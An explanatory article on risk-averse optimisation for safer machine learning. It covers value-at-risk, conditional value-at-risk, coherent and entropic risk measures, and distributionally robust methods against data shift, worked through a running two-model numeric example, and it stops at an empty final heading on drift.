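# Risk-averse optimisation for safer machine learning

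## Why average performance is a weak guide to safety

Risk-averse optimisation is a family of methods for choosing a model, policy or portfolio by its worst outcomes, rather than by its average outcome as ordinary methods do. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where analysts in the 1990s wanted a sounder measure of how much a bank or fund could lose. Machine-learning researchers borrowed it because a system with an excellent average score can still fail badly on a small share of cases, and in some uses those are the cases people care about.

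A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a medical scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. To train a model, engineers usually score its outputs with a loss, a number that is higher the worse a prediction or action turned out to be. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss could be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. Nobody knows in advance which inputs the model will receive, so its loss in use is a random quantity $L$ with a distribution of possible values, perhaps small nearly always and enormous occasionally.

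Most training boils that distribution down to its mean. Given $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, average-loss training (the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) picks the model $h$ with the smallest mean loss on them, out of some class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\ell(h; z_1) + \ell(h; z_2) + \dots + \ell(h; z_n)}{n}$$

Here $\ell(h; z_i)$ is the loss of model $h$ on example $i$. The law of large numbers justifies using the average. If the examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on, the mean loss approaches the expected loss as $n$ grows, so a model that does well in training should do well afterwards. With few examples and a very flexible class of models, the mean loss and the expected loss can differ substantially, and engineers then restrict or penalise complexity.

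Suppose model A has a loss of 1 in each of 100 cases, while model B has a loss of 0.5 in 95 cases and 8 in the other five. B's mean loss is (47.5 + 40) / 100 = 0.875, compared with 1 for A, so average-loss training selects B. That is probably the right choice if the losses are seconds of delay in a video stream, but much less clearly so if a loss of 8 means that somebody gets hurt.

### Safety as a matter of harm and ignorance

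*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) assesses average-loss training against a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a badly compressed video frame is not a safety matter however often it happens. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, which more knowledge could remove in principle, though gathering it may be impractical.

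The threshold alone separates the two models. With the threshold set at 5, model A causes no harm, while model B has a risk of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. B still has the better mean because its loss is half a point lower than A's on each of 95 harmless cases, and these reductions outweigh its five harmful cases. Under Varshney's definition, the reductions don't affect safety.

Varshney accepts that training on average loss addresses risk but objects that it ignores uncertainty. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the data the model is used on, and sometimes nobody can determine which distribution they came from, which rules out the standard corrections. Even a training set from the right distribution will lack examples in regions where inputs are rare. There, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the class of models.

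Average loss is also a weak guide when a model is used only a few times, because the law of large numbers describes the long run. If a clinic uses model B on ten patients, the chance that at least one of them suffers the loss of 8 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If exactly one does, the clinic's average loss is 1.25 rather than 0.875. Varshney gives a similar example, in which the maximum error matters more than the average for a diagnostic model that will see only a handful of patients.

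Varshney accepts minimising average loss in systems such as a web portal choosing its top news story, which can train on billions of data points and test on millions of clicks, and whose mistakes do little harm. The concerns apply to medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors do serious damage and the data may not represent the people affected.

Risk-averse training fits under safety reserves, one of four engineering strategies that Varshney applies to machine learning. An example of a safety reserve is building a bridge to hold more than the load it should ever bear. (The other three strategies are designing hazards out, such as by using models that people can interpret; failing safely, for example by having the model pass cases it is unsure of to a human; and procedural safeguards such as audits.) Write $\theta$ for whatever the designer does not know, $R(h,\theta)$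 for the expected loss of model $h$ if $\theta$ is the truth, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest expected loss that anyone who knew $\theta$ could reach. One kind of reserve is to choose the $h$ that minimises the largest shortfall, $\max_\theta \,(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta))$. The measures below use other formulas, but the designer similarly accepts somewhat worse results in ordinary conditions to gain a margin in bad ones.

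Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, surveyed alternatives to the mean and listed reasons for using them, three of which bear on safety. A model with the best possible average performance can perform very badly for under-represented groups, even when the data contain no demographic information. A model that did better than others in training can be disastrous once the data distribution changes. Decisions that are optimal on average may not hold up against rare catastrophes.

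Model B could illustrate any of these, depending on what its five bad cases are. They may come from a group, 5% of the population, for whom the model never works. They may come from a condition that is rare today but will be more common next year. B's mean is 0.5 + 7.5$q$ when a share $q$ of cases is bad, so B is no longer better than A on average once $q$ passes 6.7%. Or they may be accidents that could happen to anyone.

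Anyone who accepts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, will object that if 8 understates the loss in those five cases, we should use a larger number and keep minimising the mean. With losses of 12 instead of 8, B's mean would be 1.075 and average-loss training would select A. The objection is reasonable when the distribution is known and the losses are measured correctly. Holland and Tanabe hold that, convenience and precedent aside, there is in principle no reason to confine learning to the mean, but expected utility theory seems to be such a reason. Varshney gives the stronger reply that, where safety is at stake, people are usually unsure of the probabilities, and losses over a few uses will not average out.

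### How often and how badly

A risk measure is a rule that turns a whole distribution of losses into one number to be minimised. The mean is a risk measure in this sense, and so is the maximum. The mean can bury a disaster, and the maximum depends on a single case, so most proposals sit somewhere between them and look at a tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes that counts. A smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious. (Many papers write $\beta$ or $p$ for $1-\alpha$, so that their "95% level" is a tail fraction of 5%.)

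Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that the system exceeds in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{\,t : P(L > t) \le \alpha\,\}$$

For model A the VaR is 1 at any $\alpha$. Model B's loss exceeds 0.5 in only 5% of cases, so its VaR at $\alpha$ = 10% is 0.5. B therefore looks better on VaR, and by a wider margin than on the mean. Both VaRs would be unchanged if B's five bad losses were 8,000 each, because a cap on VaR limits how often losses exceed a threshold but not by how much. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) observed in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst $\alpha$ of cases, and thought it strange that people in finance asked for this so often when they could ask for the expected loss in those cases.

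Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or superquantile, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha$ = 10%, the ten worst cases of model B are the five losses of 8 and five of the losses of 0.5, so its CVaR is (5 × 8 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 4.25. Model A's CVaR is 1, so A is better by this measure, even though B has the lower average loss over all cases.

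The "five of the losses of 0.5" need some care, because 95 cases tie at that value. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. For model B that takes in every case and gives 0.875, the plain mean, and B wins again. Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR gives 8, which is too high. Acerbi and Tasche's definition keeps exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability by subtracting the surplus at the threshold:

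$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( E\big[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L \ge v\}\big] - v\,\big(P(L \ge v) - \alpha\big)\Big), \qquad v = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)$$

With $v$ = 0.5 this is 10 × (0.875 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 4.25, the correct value. When losses vary continuously, there are no ties and the definitions agree. The losses on a finite test set never have a continuous distribution, so the difference between the definitions can matter in machine learning.

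How strongly CVaR favours model A depends on $\alpha$:

| Tail fraction α | VaR of model B | CVaR of model B | CVaR of model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.375 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.25 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 | 8 | 1 |

At $\alpha$ = 100%, CVaR equals the mean. B has the better CVaR when $\alpha$ is above 75%, and A does when it is below. B's VaR stays at 0.5 until $\alpha$ drops below 5%, then jumps to 8, so two engineers who set $\alpha$ at 5% and 4.9% would reach opposite conclusions about B. CVaR changes continuously with $\alpha$, which Acerbi and Tasche count among its advantages, but the mathematics does not determine which $\alpha$ to use.

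### Turning CVaR into something a computer can minimise

The definition of CVaR is awkward for training. Which cases belong to the worst tenth depends on the model, the model changes at every step, and so the set of cases in the average keeps changing too. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this while working on investment portfolios. They showed that

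$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{t}\;\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(L - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The variable $t$ is a threshold, and only the part of a loss above $t$ contributes to the expectation. One can think of $t$ as money set aside in advance to cover losses. Each unit set aside costs 1, and each unit of expected loss beyond the reserve costs $1/\alpha$, which is 10 when $\alpha$ is 10%. CVaR is the lowest total cost over all choices of $t$.

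For model B at $t$ = 0.5, the 95 ordinary cases add nothing and the five bad ones each exceed the threshold by 7.5, so the formula gives 0.5 + 10 × (0.05 × 7.5) = 0.5 + 3.75 = 4.25. This equals the average of the ten worst cases. Other thresholds give higher values, such as 5.15 at $t$ = 0.4 and 4.5 at $t$ = 1.

The best $t$ is model B's VaR. Raising $t$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the first term by $\delta$ and reduces the second by about $\delta \times P(L > t)/\alpha$. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of losses lie above $t$, and VaR is defined as the point where that stops being true. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed losses without ties. *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) gives a short proof along these lines that also covers ties, as a case like model B requires.

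In practice, a training procedure can adjust the model and $t$ together without first calculating the VaR. For a sample of $n$ cases, it minimises $t + \frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_i \max(L_i - t, 0)$, which uses an ordinary sum over examples. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall), the whole expression is convex too, and standard methods will find the true minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so most modern systems lack that guarantee, although engineers can still use the formula as a training objective.

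Rockafellar and Uryasev also found that when losses follow a normal distribution, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance selects the same portfolio from those with the same expected return. This is because VaR and CVaR then both equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The choice of measure matters for lopsided distributions like model B's, where most losses are small and a few are huge.

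### Coherent measures, and where VaR fails

So far the case against VaR rests on one example. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, gave the argument a general form by proposing four properties that a measure of risk should have, and they called a measure with all four coherent. For losses $L$ and $M$ and a risk measure $\rho$ the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if $L \le M$ in every case, then $\rho(L) \le \rho(M)$.
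- Translation invariance: $\rho(L + a) = \rho(L) + a$, so a certain extra loss of $a$ adds exactly $a$ to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(cL) = c\,\rho(L)$ for any $c > 0$, so doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(L + M) \le \rho(L) + \rho(M)$, so the risk of a whole is at most the sum of the risks of its parts.

VaR satisfies the first three and fails subadditivity. For example, a machine might have three components, each with model B's losses, that run on the same 100 cases, and no two fail on the same case. Each component has a VaR of 0.5 at $\alpha$ = 10%, which adds up to 1.5. The machine loses 8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 9 in 15 cases and 1.5 in the other 85. Since its loss exceeds 1.5 in more than 10% of cases, its VaR is 9, which is more than the components' total of 1.5. An inspector who passed each component on its VaR would have no warning of the machine's larger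 losses.

With CVaR this cannot happen. The three components each have a CVaR of 4.25, which adds up to 12.75, while the machine's CVaR is 9. One of the seven general proofs that Embrechts and Wang collect starts with the worst tenth of cases for the machine as a whole. Over those cases, no component can have a higher average loss than it has over its own worst tenth. Adding up the components' averages gives subadditivity. The same reasoning shows that CVaR is the highest average loss over any tenth of the cases, which connects it to changes in the mix of data.

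Acerbi and Tasche insisted that any sensible set of axioms must require subadditivity. Embrechts and Wang mention that other researchers have disputed this requirement. For safety work, the component example seems reason enough to want subadditivity, at least where people approve a system part by part.

### Spectral and entropic measures

CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight and every other case none. Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced, let the weight vary with how bad the case is:

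$$\rho_\phi(L) = \int_0^1 \phi(p)\,\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)\,dp$$

Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if the weights $\phi(p)$ are non-negative, sum to one over the interval, and never increase as $p$ moves from the worst cases towards the best. CVaR meets these conditions, with $\phi = 1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero afterwards. VaR does not, because it puts all its weight on the threshold and none on the worse cases beyond it. A simple spectral measure is half the mean plus half the CVaR, which at $\alpha$ = 10% comes to about 2.56 for model B and 1 for model A. A designer might prefer it to CVaR alone because it also reflects how the system performs on ordinary days.

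The entropic risk measure, which machine-learning papers also call tilted risk, has no cut-off and magnifies large losses exponentially:

$$\rho_\gamma(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log E\big[e^{\gamma L}\big], \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The measure approaches the mean loss as $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero and the largest loss as $\gamma$ grows. Model B scores about 1.04 at $\gamma$ = 0.1, slightly worse than model A, and about 5.01 at $\gamma$ = 1. The entropic measure is not coherent, because doubling the losses does not double the result. Changing the units of loss therefore acts like changing $\gamma$.

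### What the proposal takes for granted

All of these measures are calculated from the recorded losses, so if those losses do not reflect harm, the average of the worst tenth will not either. Suppose the scoring scale for models A and B had a maximum of 1, so that each of B's five disasters was scored as a loss of 1. B's CVaR at 10% would then be 0.75, and B would look safer than A on every measure above.

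Many real classifiers are scored with a loss at least this crude, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. When the error rate $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the CVaR of such a loss is $p/\alpha$, so ranking models by CVaR is the same as ranking them by error rate. Holland and Tanabe report a similar result by Zhai and colleagues, that the CVaR objective reduces to the ordinary average with this kind of loss.

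Varshney also objects that a standard loss depends only on the prediction and the truth, not on whom the prediction is about, although the same error may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. A loan applicant wants approval whatever the odds of repayment, the lender wants approval only where repayment is likely, and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly. The usual loss function reflects the lender's view. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, thought it nearly impossible to list all the possible outcomes for surgical robots, self-driving cars and other software-controlled machinery, let alone to ask people how bad each would be.

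The proposal also needs harmful cases to appear in the data, because CVaR describes the tail of a distribution but in practice is estimated from a sample. It accounts for randomness in outcomes but does not, by itself, address the epistemic uncertainty that makes up half of Varshney's definition. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats the two problems separately. An agent that knows the probabilities and wants a good VaR can choose a set of states that very probably contains the true one and plan for the worst state in that set. An agent that does not know the probabilities needs an additional tool, such as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence.

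Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that in systems with very large outcome spaces, training samples cannot cover even a modest part of what might happen. Samples can also miss failures in a much smaller problem. Twenty cases drawn at random from model B's distribution have a 36% chance of including none of its failures. On such a sample, B scores 0.5 on the mean, and on VaR and CVaR at every $\alpha$, so an engineer who minimises any of them will choose B.

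## Which data shifts a tail-risk objective covers

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Using the model at a hospital with older patients could cause one, as could a new camera or a change in which patients doctors send for a blood test. CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of today's cases, is also the highest average loss across a certain range of future populations, so minimising it gives an exact guarantee against some of these shifts.

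### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

As before, model B has a loss of 8 in five cases out of 100 and 0.5 in the other 95. Each case has a weight of 1/100 in the average. Suppose an adversary can change the weights to make B's average loss as high as possible, but can't raise any weight above ten times its present value. The adversary would give each of the five hard cases the maximum weight of 0.1. That uses half the total weight, and the other half has to go to ordinary cases, so the average becomes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25, which equals B's CVaR at $\alpha$ = 10%.

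The two numbers agree for any model. If the cap is $1/\alpha$ times the present weight, the adversary does best by loading the worst cases up to the cap, and the total weight reaches one exactly when the worst fraction $\alpha$ is full. Write $P$ for the distribution of the training data and $Q$ for a reweighted version of it. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max\big\{\,E_Q[L] \;:\; Q(S) \le P(S)/\alpha \ \text{ for every set of cases } S\,\big\}$$

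Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a short proof. For any permitted $Q$ and any threshold $t$,

$$E_Q[L] \;\le\; t + E_Q[\max(L-t,0)] \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_P[\max(L-t,0)]$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ is never more than $t + \max(L-t,0)$. The second holds because $Q$ gives no case more than $1/\alpha$ times its weight under $P$, and the quantity inside the expectation is never negative. Both hold for every $t$, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, where it equals CVaR. So no permitted reweighting can produce an average above CVaR, and the adversary's plan produces an average equal to CVaR.

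If a model has a CVaR of 4.25 at $\alpha$ = 10%, its mean loss will therefore be at most 4.25 in any future population where no kind of case is more than ten times as common as in the training data. For model B, this bound covers an increase in hard cases from 5% to 50% of the population. At 60%, hard cases are twelve times as common as in training, and B's mean loss is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 5.0, which exceeds the bound. Covering that population requires $\alpha$ = 1/12, at which B's CVaR is 5.0. Setting $\alpha$ = 5% covers even a population made up entirely of hard cases, and B's CVaR is then 8. Model A's loss is 1 for any mix of cases.

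The guarantee applies to the mean loss after the shift, but the new population also has a tail, where losses can be higher. Once half the cases are hard, B's CVaR at 10% is 8. To bound the mean loss on the worst tenth of a population that has shifted tenfold, an engineer has to minimise CVaR at $\alpha$ = 1% on today's data. The shift can multiply the weight of a case by up to ten, and taking the worst tenth can multiply it by ten again, for a total of up to a hundred.

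### Distributionally robust optimisation

Minimising CVaR is one instance of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means minimising the highest expected loss over every distribution in a chosen collection, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; E_Q[\ell(h; Z)]$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, this is average-loss training. If it contains every distribution over the possible cases, only the single worst case matters. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, present DRO as a compromise between these extremes. They credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. (Many papers, including theirs, say "ambiguity set" for uncertainty set.)

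Like CVaR, any risk measure that has Artzner and colleagues' four properties of coherence and meets a technical continuity condition is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing a set of shifts, even if unknowingly. For example, the set for half the mean plus half the CVaR at 10% contains the reweightings that multiply each case's frequency by between 0.5 and 5.5. Model B's hard cases can then grow to 27.5%, which gives the 2.56 that B scored on that measure earlier.

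### Groups that nobody has identified

The reweighting theorem also implies that the mean loss of any group making up at least $\alpha$ of the present population cannot exceed the CVaR. Suppose $\alpha$ = 10% and a group makes up 12% of the cases. Reweighting the data until only that group is left multiplies the frequency of its members by 1/0.12, or about 8.3. This is below the limit of $1/\alpha$ = 10, so the reweighting is in the set the theorem covers, and the group's mean loss is at most the CVaR.

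In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) describe a tail-risk objective as covering a distribution $Q$ exactly when the training population is a mixture of $Q$ and something else, with $Q$ making up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. The objective therefore covers a future population only if that population is already a sizeable part of today's.

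Minimising CVaR does not require group labels, which are sometimes unavailable. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that US law bars lenders from asking loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. A lender could still bound the loss of every racial group above a certain size by minimising CVaR, provided the recorded losses reflect what matters to the applicants.

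The main limitation is that a group smaller than $\alpha$ can have a mean loss higher than the CVaR. If model B's five hard cases are a group, they make up 5% of the population and have a mean loss of 8, compared with a CVaR of 4.25 at $\alpha$ = 10%. When losses are never negative, a group half the size of $\alpha$ can have a mean loss of up to twice the CVaR, and a group a tenth the size of $\alpha$ can have up to ten times the CVaR. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on protecting groups without group labels in the training data, recommends using the bound when $\alpha$ is close to the size of the smallest group. A much smaller $\alpha$ would still give a valid bound, but a loose one.

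The bound can also be loose when the data are coarse. Suppose the records show only whether a case was hard or ordinary. Then the only groups we can form with at least 10% of the population are the ordinary cases, with a mean loss of 0.5, and the whole population, with a mean loss of 0.875. Both are far below the CVaR of 4.25. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve their own supporting software, notes that the group guarantee holds even if the data are not continuous, although the worst group's mean loss may then be below the CVaR.

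Duchi and Namkoong analyse how a simple estimate changes as $\alpha$ shrinks. The same estimate applies to several groups under squared-error loss. Each group has its own true value, and individuals vary around it with the same normally distributed noise. If 90% of people belong to a group centred on 0 and 10% to a group centred on 10, minimising average loss gives an estimate of 1. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the estimate with the lowest CVaR approaches 5, which minimises the expected loss of whichever group is worse off, even though the method uses no group labels. This considerably raises the majority's expected error.

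### Changes in the overall mix

A cap on each case's weight is only one way to limit a shift. Early work on DRO often used sets of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, and that ample data would rule many of them out. Ben-Tal and colleagues, among others, switched to sets of distributions near the observed one.

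A divergence is a common measure of how near $Q$ is to $P$. Let $w$ be the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the frequency of a case. A divergence is the average over the training data of some convex function $f(w)$ that is zero at $w = 1$, and a divergence ball contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most a radius $r$. With $f(w) = (w-1)^2$, the $\chi^2$ divergence, raising the share of model B's hard cases from 5% to $q$ gives a divergence of $(q - 0.05)^2/0.0475$. A radius of 1 allows a share of up to 26.8%, for a worst-case mean loss of 2.51. A radius of about 4.26 allows up to 50%, which raises the worst-case mean loss to 4.25, the same as CVaR at 10%.

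The two sets treat rarer cases quite differently. Consider a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases. The CVaR set at $\alpha$ = 10% lets it become ten times as common, or 0.1% of cases. The $\chi^2$ ball with radius 4.26 lets it become about 207 times as common, or 2.1%, because the ball limits the average squared change and a very rare case adds little to that average. Duchi and Namkoong's formula for the worst case over the ball shows the same preference from another side:

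$$\max_{\chi^2(Q,P)\,\le\, r} E_Q[L] = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{E_P\big[\max(L-t,0)^2\big]} \,\Big\}$$

This resembles Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, but it squares the excess over the threshold, so losses far out in the tail count for more. (The equality requires $r$ to be positive.) The divergence ball seems the better choice for rare catastrophes. CVaR is easier to interpret when the concern is a group of a certain size, and Duchi and Namkoong say that matching a divergence ball to a group size is difficult.

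The entropic measure has its own version of the guarantee. It goes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which $f(w) = w\log w - w + 1$. For any shift from $P$ to $Q$ and any $\gamma > 0$,

$$E_Q[L] \;\le\; \rho_\gamma(L) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}{\gamma}$$

Moving model B's hard cases from 5% to 50% gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83. At $\gamma$ = 0.39, the entropic measure is about 2.13 and the second term is about 2.12, which add up to the actual mean loss of 4.25 after the shift. The entropic measure alone would understate this loss, so a designer who uses it has to add the second term to account for the size of the shift.

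All these sets cover changes in how often cases occur, but not the appearance of new cases. Duchi and Namkoong mention speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents. If such a system becomes popular in a new region, a divergence ball can cover the new mix of accents, as long as the training recordings include every accent in it.

### Known groups and changing outcomes

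When the data record which group each case belongs to, a designer can leave the group shares entirely open. Group DRO uses the set of all mixtures of the group distributions $P_1, \dots, P_G$. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write its objective as

$$\min_h \;\max_{q}\; \sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g\, E_{P_g}[\ell(h;Z)], \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g} q_g = 1$$

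A weighted average is never higher than its highest component, so the maximum is reached with all the weight on the worst group. For model B, with hard and ordinary cases as the two groups, the objective is 8 however rare the hard cases are. Group DRO therefore covers groups whose share of the data is far below any practical $\alpha$. But someone has to define the groups, and the distribution within each must not change.

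*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand et al., 2026) applies group DRO to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Each combination is a group, and the same test on different equipment counts as a different test. Group DRO covers changes in how often doctors order each combination, which can happen as clinical practice evolves. It also covers a hospital replacing its scanner with a model that other hospitals in the data already use, because this changes the mixture of existing groups, but it does not cover a switch to a scanner that no hospital in the data used.

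The same paper argues against comparing groups by their raw losses. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.9 that even the best possible model could only reduce to 0.85, because its patients had only uninformative tests. Another group has a loss of 0.6 that could fall to 0.2. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, where it can reduce the loss by at most 0.05, even though the second group's loss could fall by 0.4. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest excess loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the best it could have. This is close to Varshney's safety reserve, which also minimises a largest shortfall. Excess loss is a sensible guide for training, but patients in the first group are still at risk even if their loss is unavoidable. A hospital might do better to order another test for them.

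A middle course between average-loss training and group DRO is to let known groups grow by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses such a cap for regression on data from several environments. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the environment explains and a remainder, and applies CVaR only to the first part, so an environment gets no extra weight merely because its outcomes are noisy. But covering an environment's shift does not necessarily bound the model's total loss in that environment, since the noise there may be worse than average.

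Label shift is the special case where the groups are the outcomes. During a flu season, the share of patients with flu rises, but flu patients have the same symptoms as before. Training a model with group DRO on the two groups, flu and no flu, bounds its mean loss whatever share of patients has flu. If a new strain causes different symptoms, the bound no longer applies.

### Changes in inputs, or in one decision

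The CVaR guarantee covers any tenth of the cases, including a tenth that did badly only by chance. Suppose model B fails at random, with the same 5% chance on every input. Its worst tenth of cases still has an average loss of 4.25, but changing the inputs alone could not produce that average, because every input has an expected loss of 0.875.

Duchi and colleagues therefore consider shifts in the inputs $X$ while the distribution of outcomes for each input stays fixed, which is known as covariate shift. The worst expected loss over input populations that make up at least $\alpha$ of the present one is

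$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(E[L \mid X]\big)$$

The formula averages over chance in the outcome before taking the tail. If hard cases can be identified from the inputs, model B still scores 4.25 at $\alpha$ = 10%. If its failures are pure accidents, it scores 0.875 at every $\alpha$ and beats A. Ordinary CVaR would favour A in both situations, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit accidents but overcautious if the only worry is a different population. Averaging first is also harder to calculate, because few datasets contain several outcomes for the same input, and Duchi and colleagues have to assume that expected loss varies smoothly from one input to the next.

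A designer can narrow the set further by letting only some inputs shift. The big computer-vision datasets draw their images mostly from western Europe and the United States, and Duchi and colleagues suggest covering only changes in geographic location.

Assuming a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes is plausible when people produce the labels by looking at the inputs, as with photographs, but much less so when something unrecorded affects the outcome. Duchi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend from the type of crime. Income and location also matter and differ between racial groups, but the data do not include them, so the same type of crime can go with different reoffending rates in different groups. They extend the method to cover a limited amount of such hidden influence.

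Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user choose one conditional distribution to vary. The user divides the variables into immutable ones $Z$, mutable ones $W$ and the rest, $V$, and writes the data distribution as

$$P(V \mid W, Z)\;P(W \mid Z)\;P(Z)$$

Only the middle factor may change. The paper's example is a diagnostic model that relies on a test and is moved to a hospital where doctors rarely order it. Here $W$ is the test order, and $Z$ contains the patient information that doctors use to decide on it. In an experiment on a real diagnostic model, the worst-case population had a very different age distribution when all the inputs could shift, but the same age distribution when only test ordering could.

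Suppose that 20 of model B's 100 patients are elderly, and that the five hard cases are elderly patients who did not have the test. Unrestricted reweighting at $\alpha$ = 10% makes such patients half the population and gives a mean loss of 4.25. If ages must stay fixed, every elderly patient may go without the test, but the elderly remain a fifth of the population, so the worst mean loss is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.0. The second figure is more useful to someone planning for a change in hospital policy.

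Subbaswamy and colleagues add that the result can be read as the effect of a new policy only if $Z$ contains enough of the reasons behind the old decisions. If doctors withheld the test from patients who looked too frail for it, and nobody recorded frailty, we can learn little from the untested patients in the data about what would happen if the hospital stopped testing healthy ones.

### Inputs that move slightly

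Reweighting cannot capture some very small changes in the data. Suppose a new camera makes every image 2% brighter. No new image is identical to an old one, so no reweighting of the old images produces the new ones, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is infinite.

Wasserstein distance measures such a change by how far the data have to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of the training data. If the model's loss rises by at most $K$ for each unit of distance a data point moves, then its mean loss on any distribution in the ball is at most $Kr$ above its mean loss on the training data.

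If the transport cost is the change in brightness, the new camera's images lie within a small Wasserstein ball. A big change in the mix can lie far outside it, because turning 45% of the population from ordinary cases into hard ones may mean moving a lot of probability mass a long way. The choice of cost matters because rotating an image slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing what the image shows, so a ball based on pixel differences may exclude a common, harmless change.

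For a neural network, finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is generally intractable. Sinha and colleagues replaced the fixed radius with a penalty $\lambda$ on movement, as Konti and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. The worst case then separates into one problem for each training example $z$:

$$E_P\Big[\,\max_{z'}\,\big\{\ell(h; z') - \lambda\, c(z, z')\big\}\Big]$$

Here $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving $z$ to $z'$. The training procedure takes several steps to move each example in a direction that increases the penalised loss, then trains the model on the altered examples. Adversarial training similarly trains a model on inputs altered slightly to mislead it. In the version associated with Madry and colleagues, each input may move up to a fixed distance. For neural networks, the search for the worst alteration is approximate, so a model can withstand the alterations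 the search finds and still be vulnerable to one it missed.

Designers can combine these sets. Konti and colleagues' 2025 method puts a Wasserstein ball around each known group and allows any mixture of the groups, which would suit a hospital network whose patient mix and equipment are both changing. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) minimises the highest CVaR, rather than the highest mean, over a Wasserstein ball, so it covers both small movements of the data and a reweighting of the moved data.

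Wasserstein distance requires the old and new data to be of the same kind. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, consider a policymaker in a pandemic who lacks data on who infects whom but has data from a social network. They compare the two through the distances between points within each dataset, so they don't need to define a distance between a social-media account and an infection. CVaR and group DRO are special cases of their set of distributions. The policymaker still has to judge whether the social network resembles the epidemic closely enough.

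### Drift, and shifts the system causes

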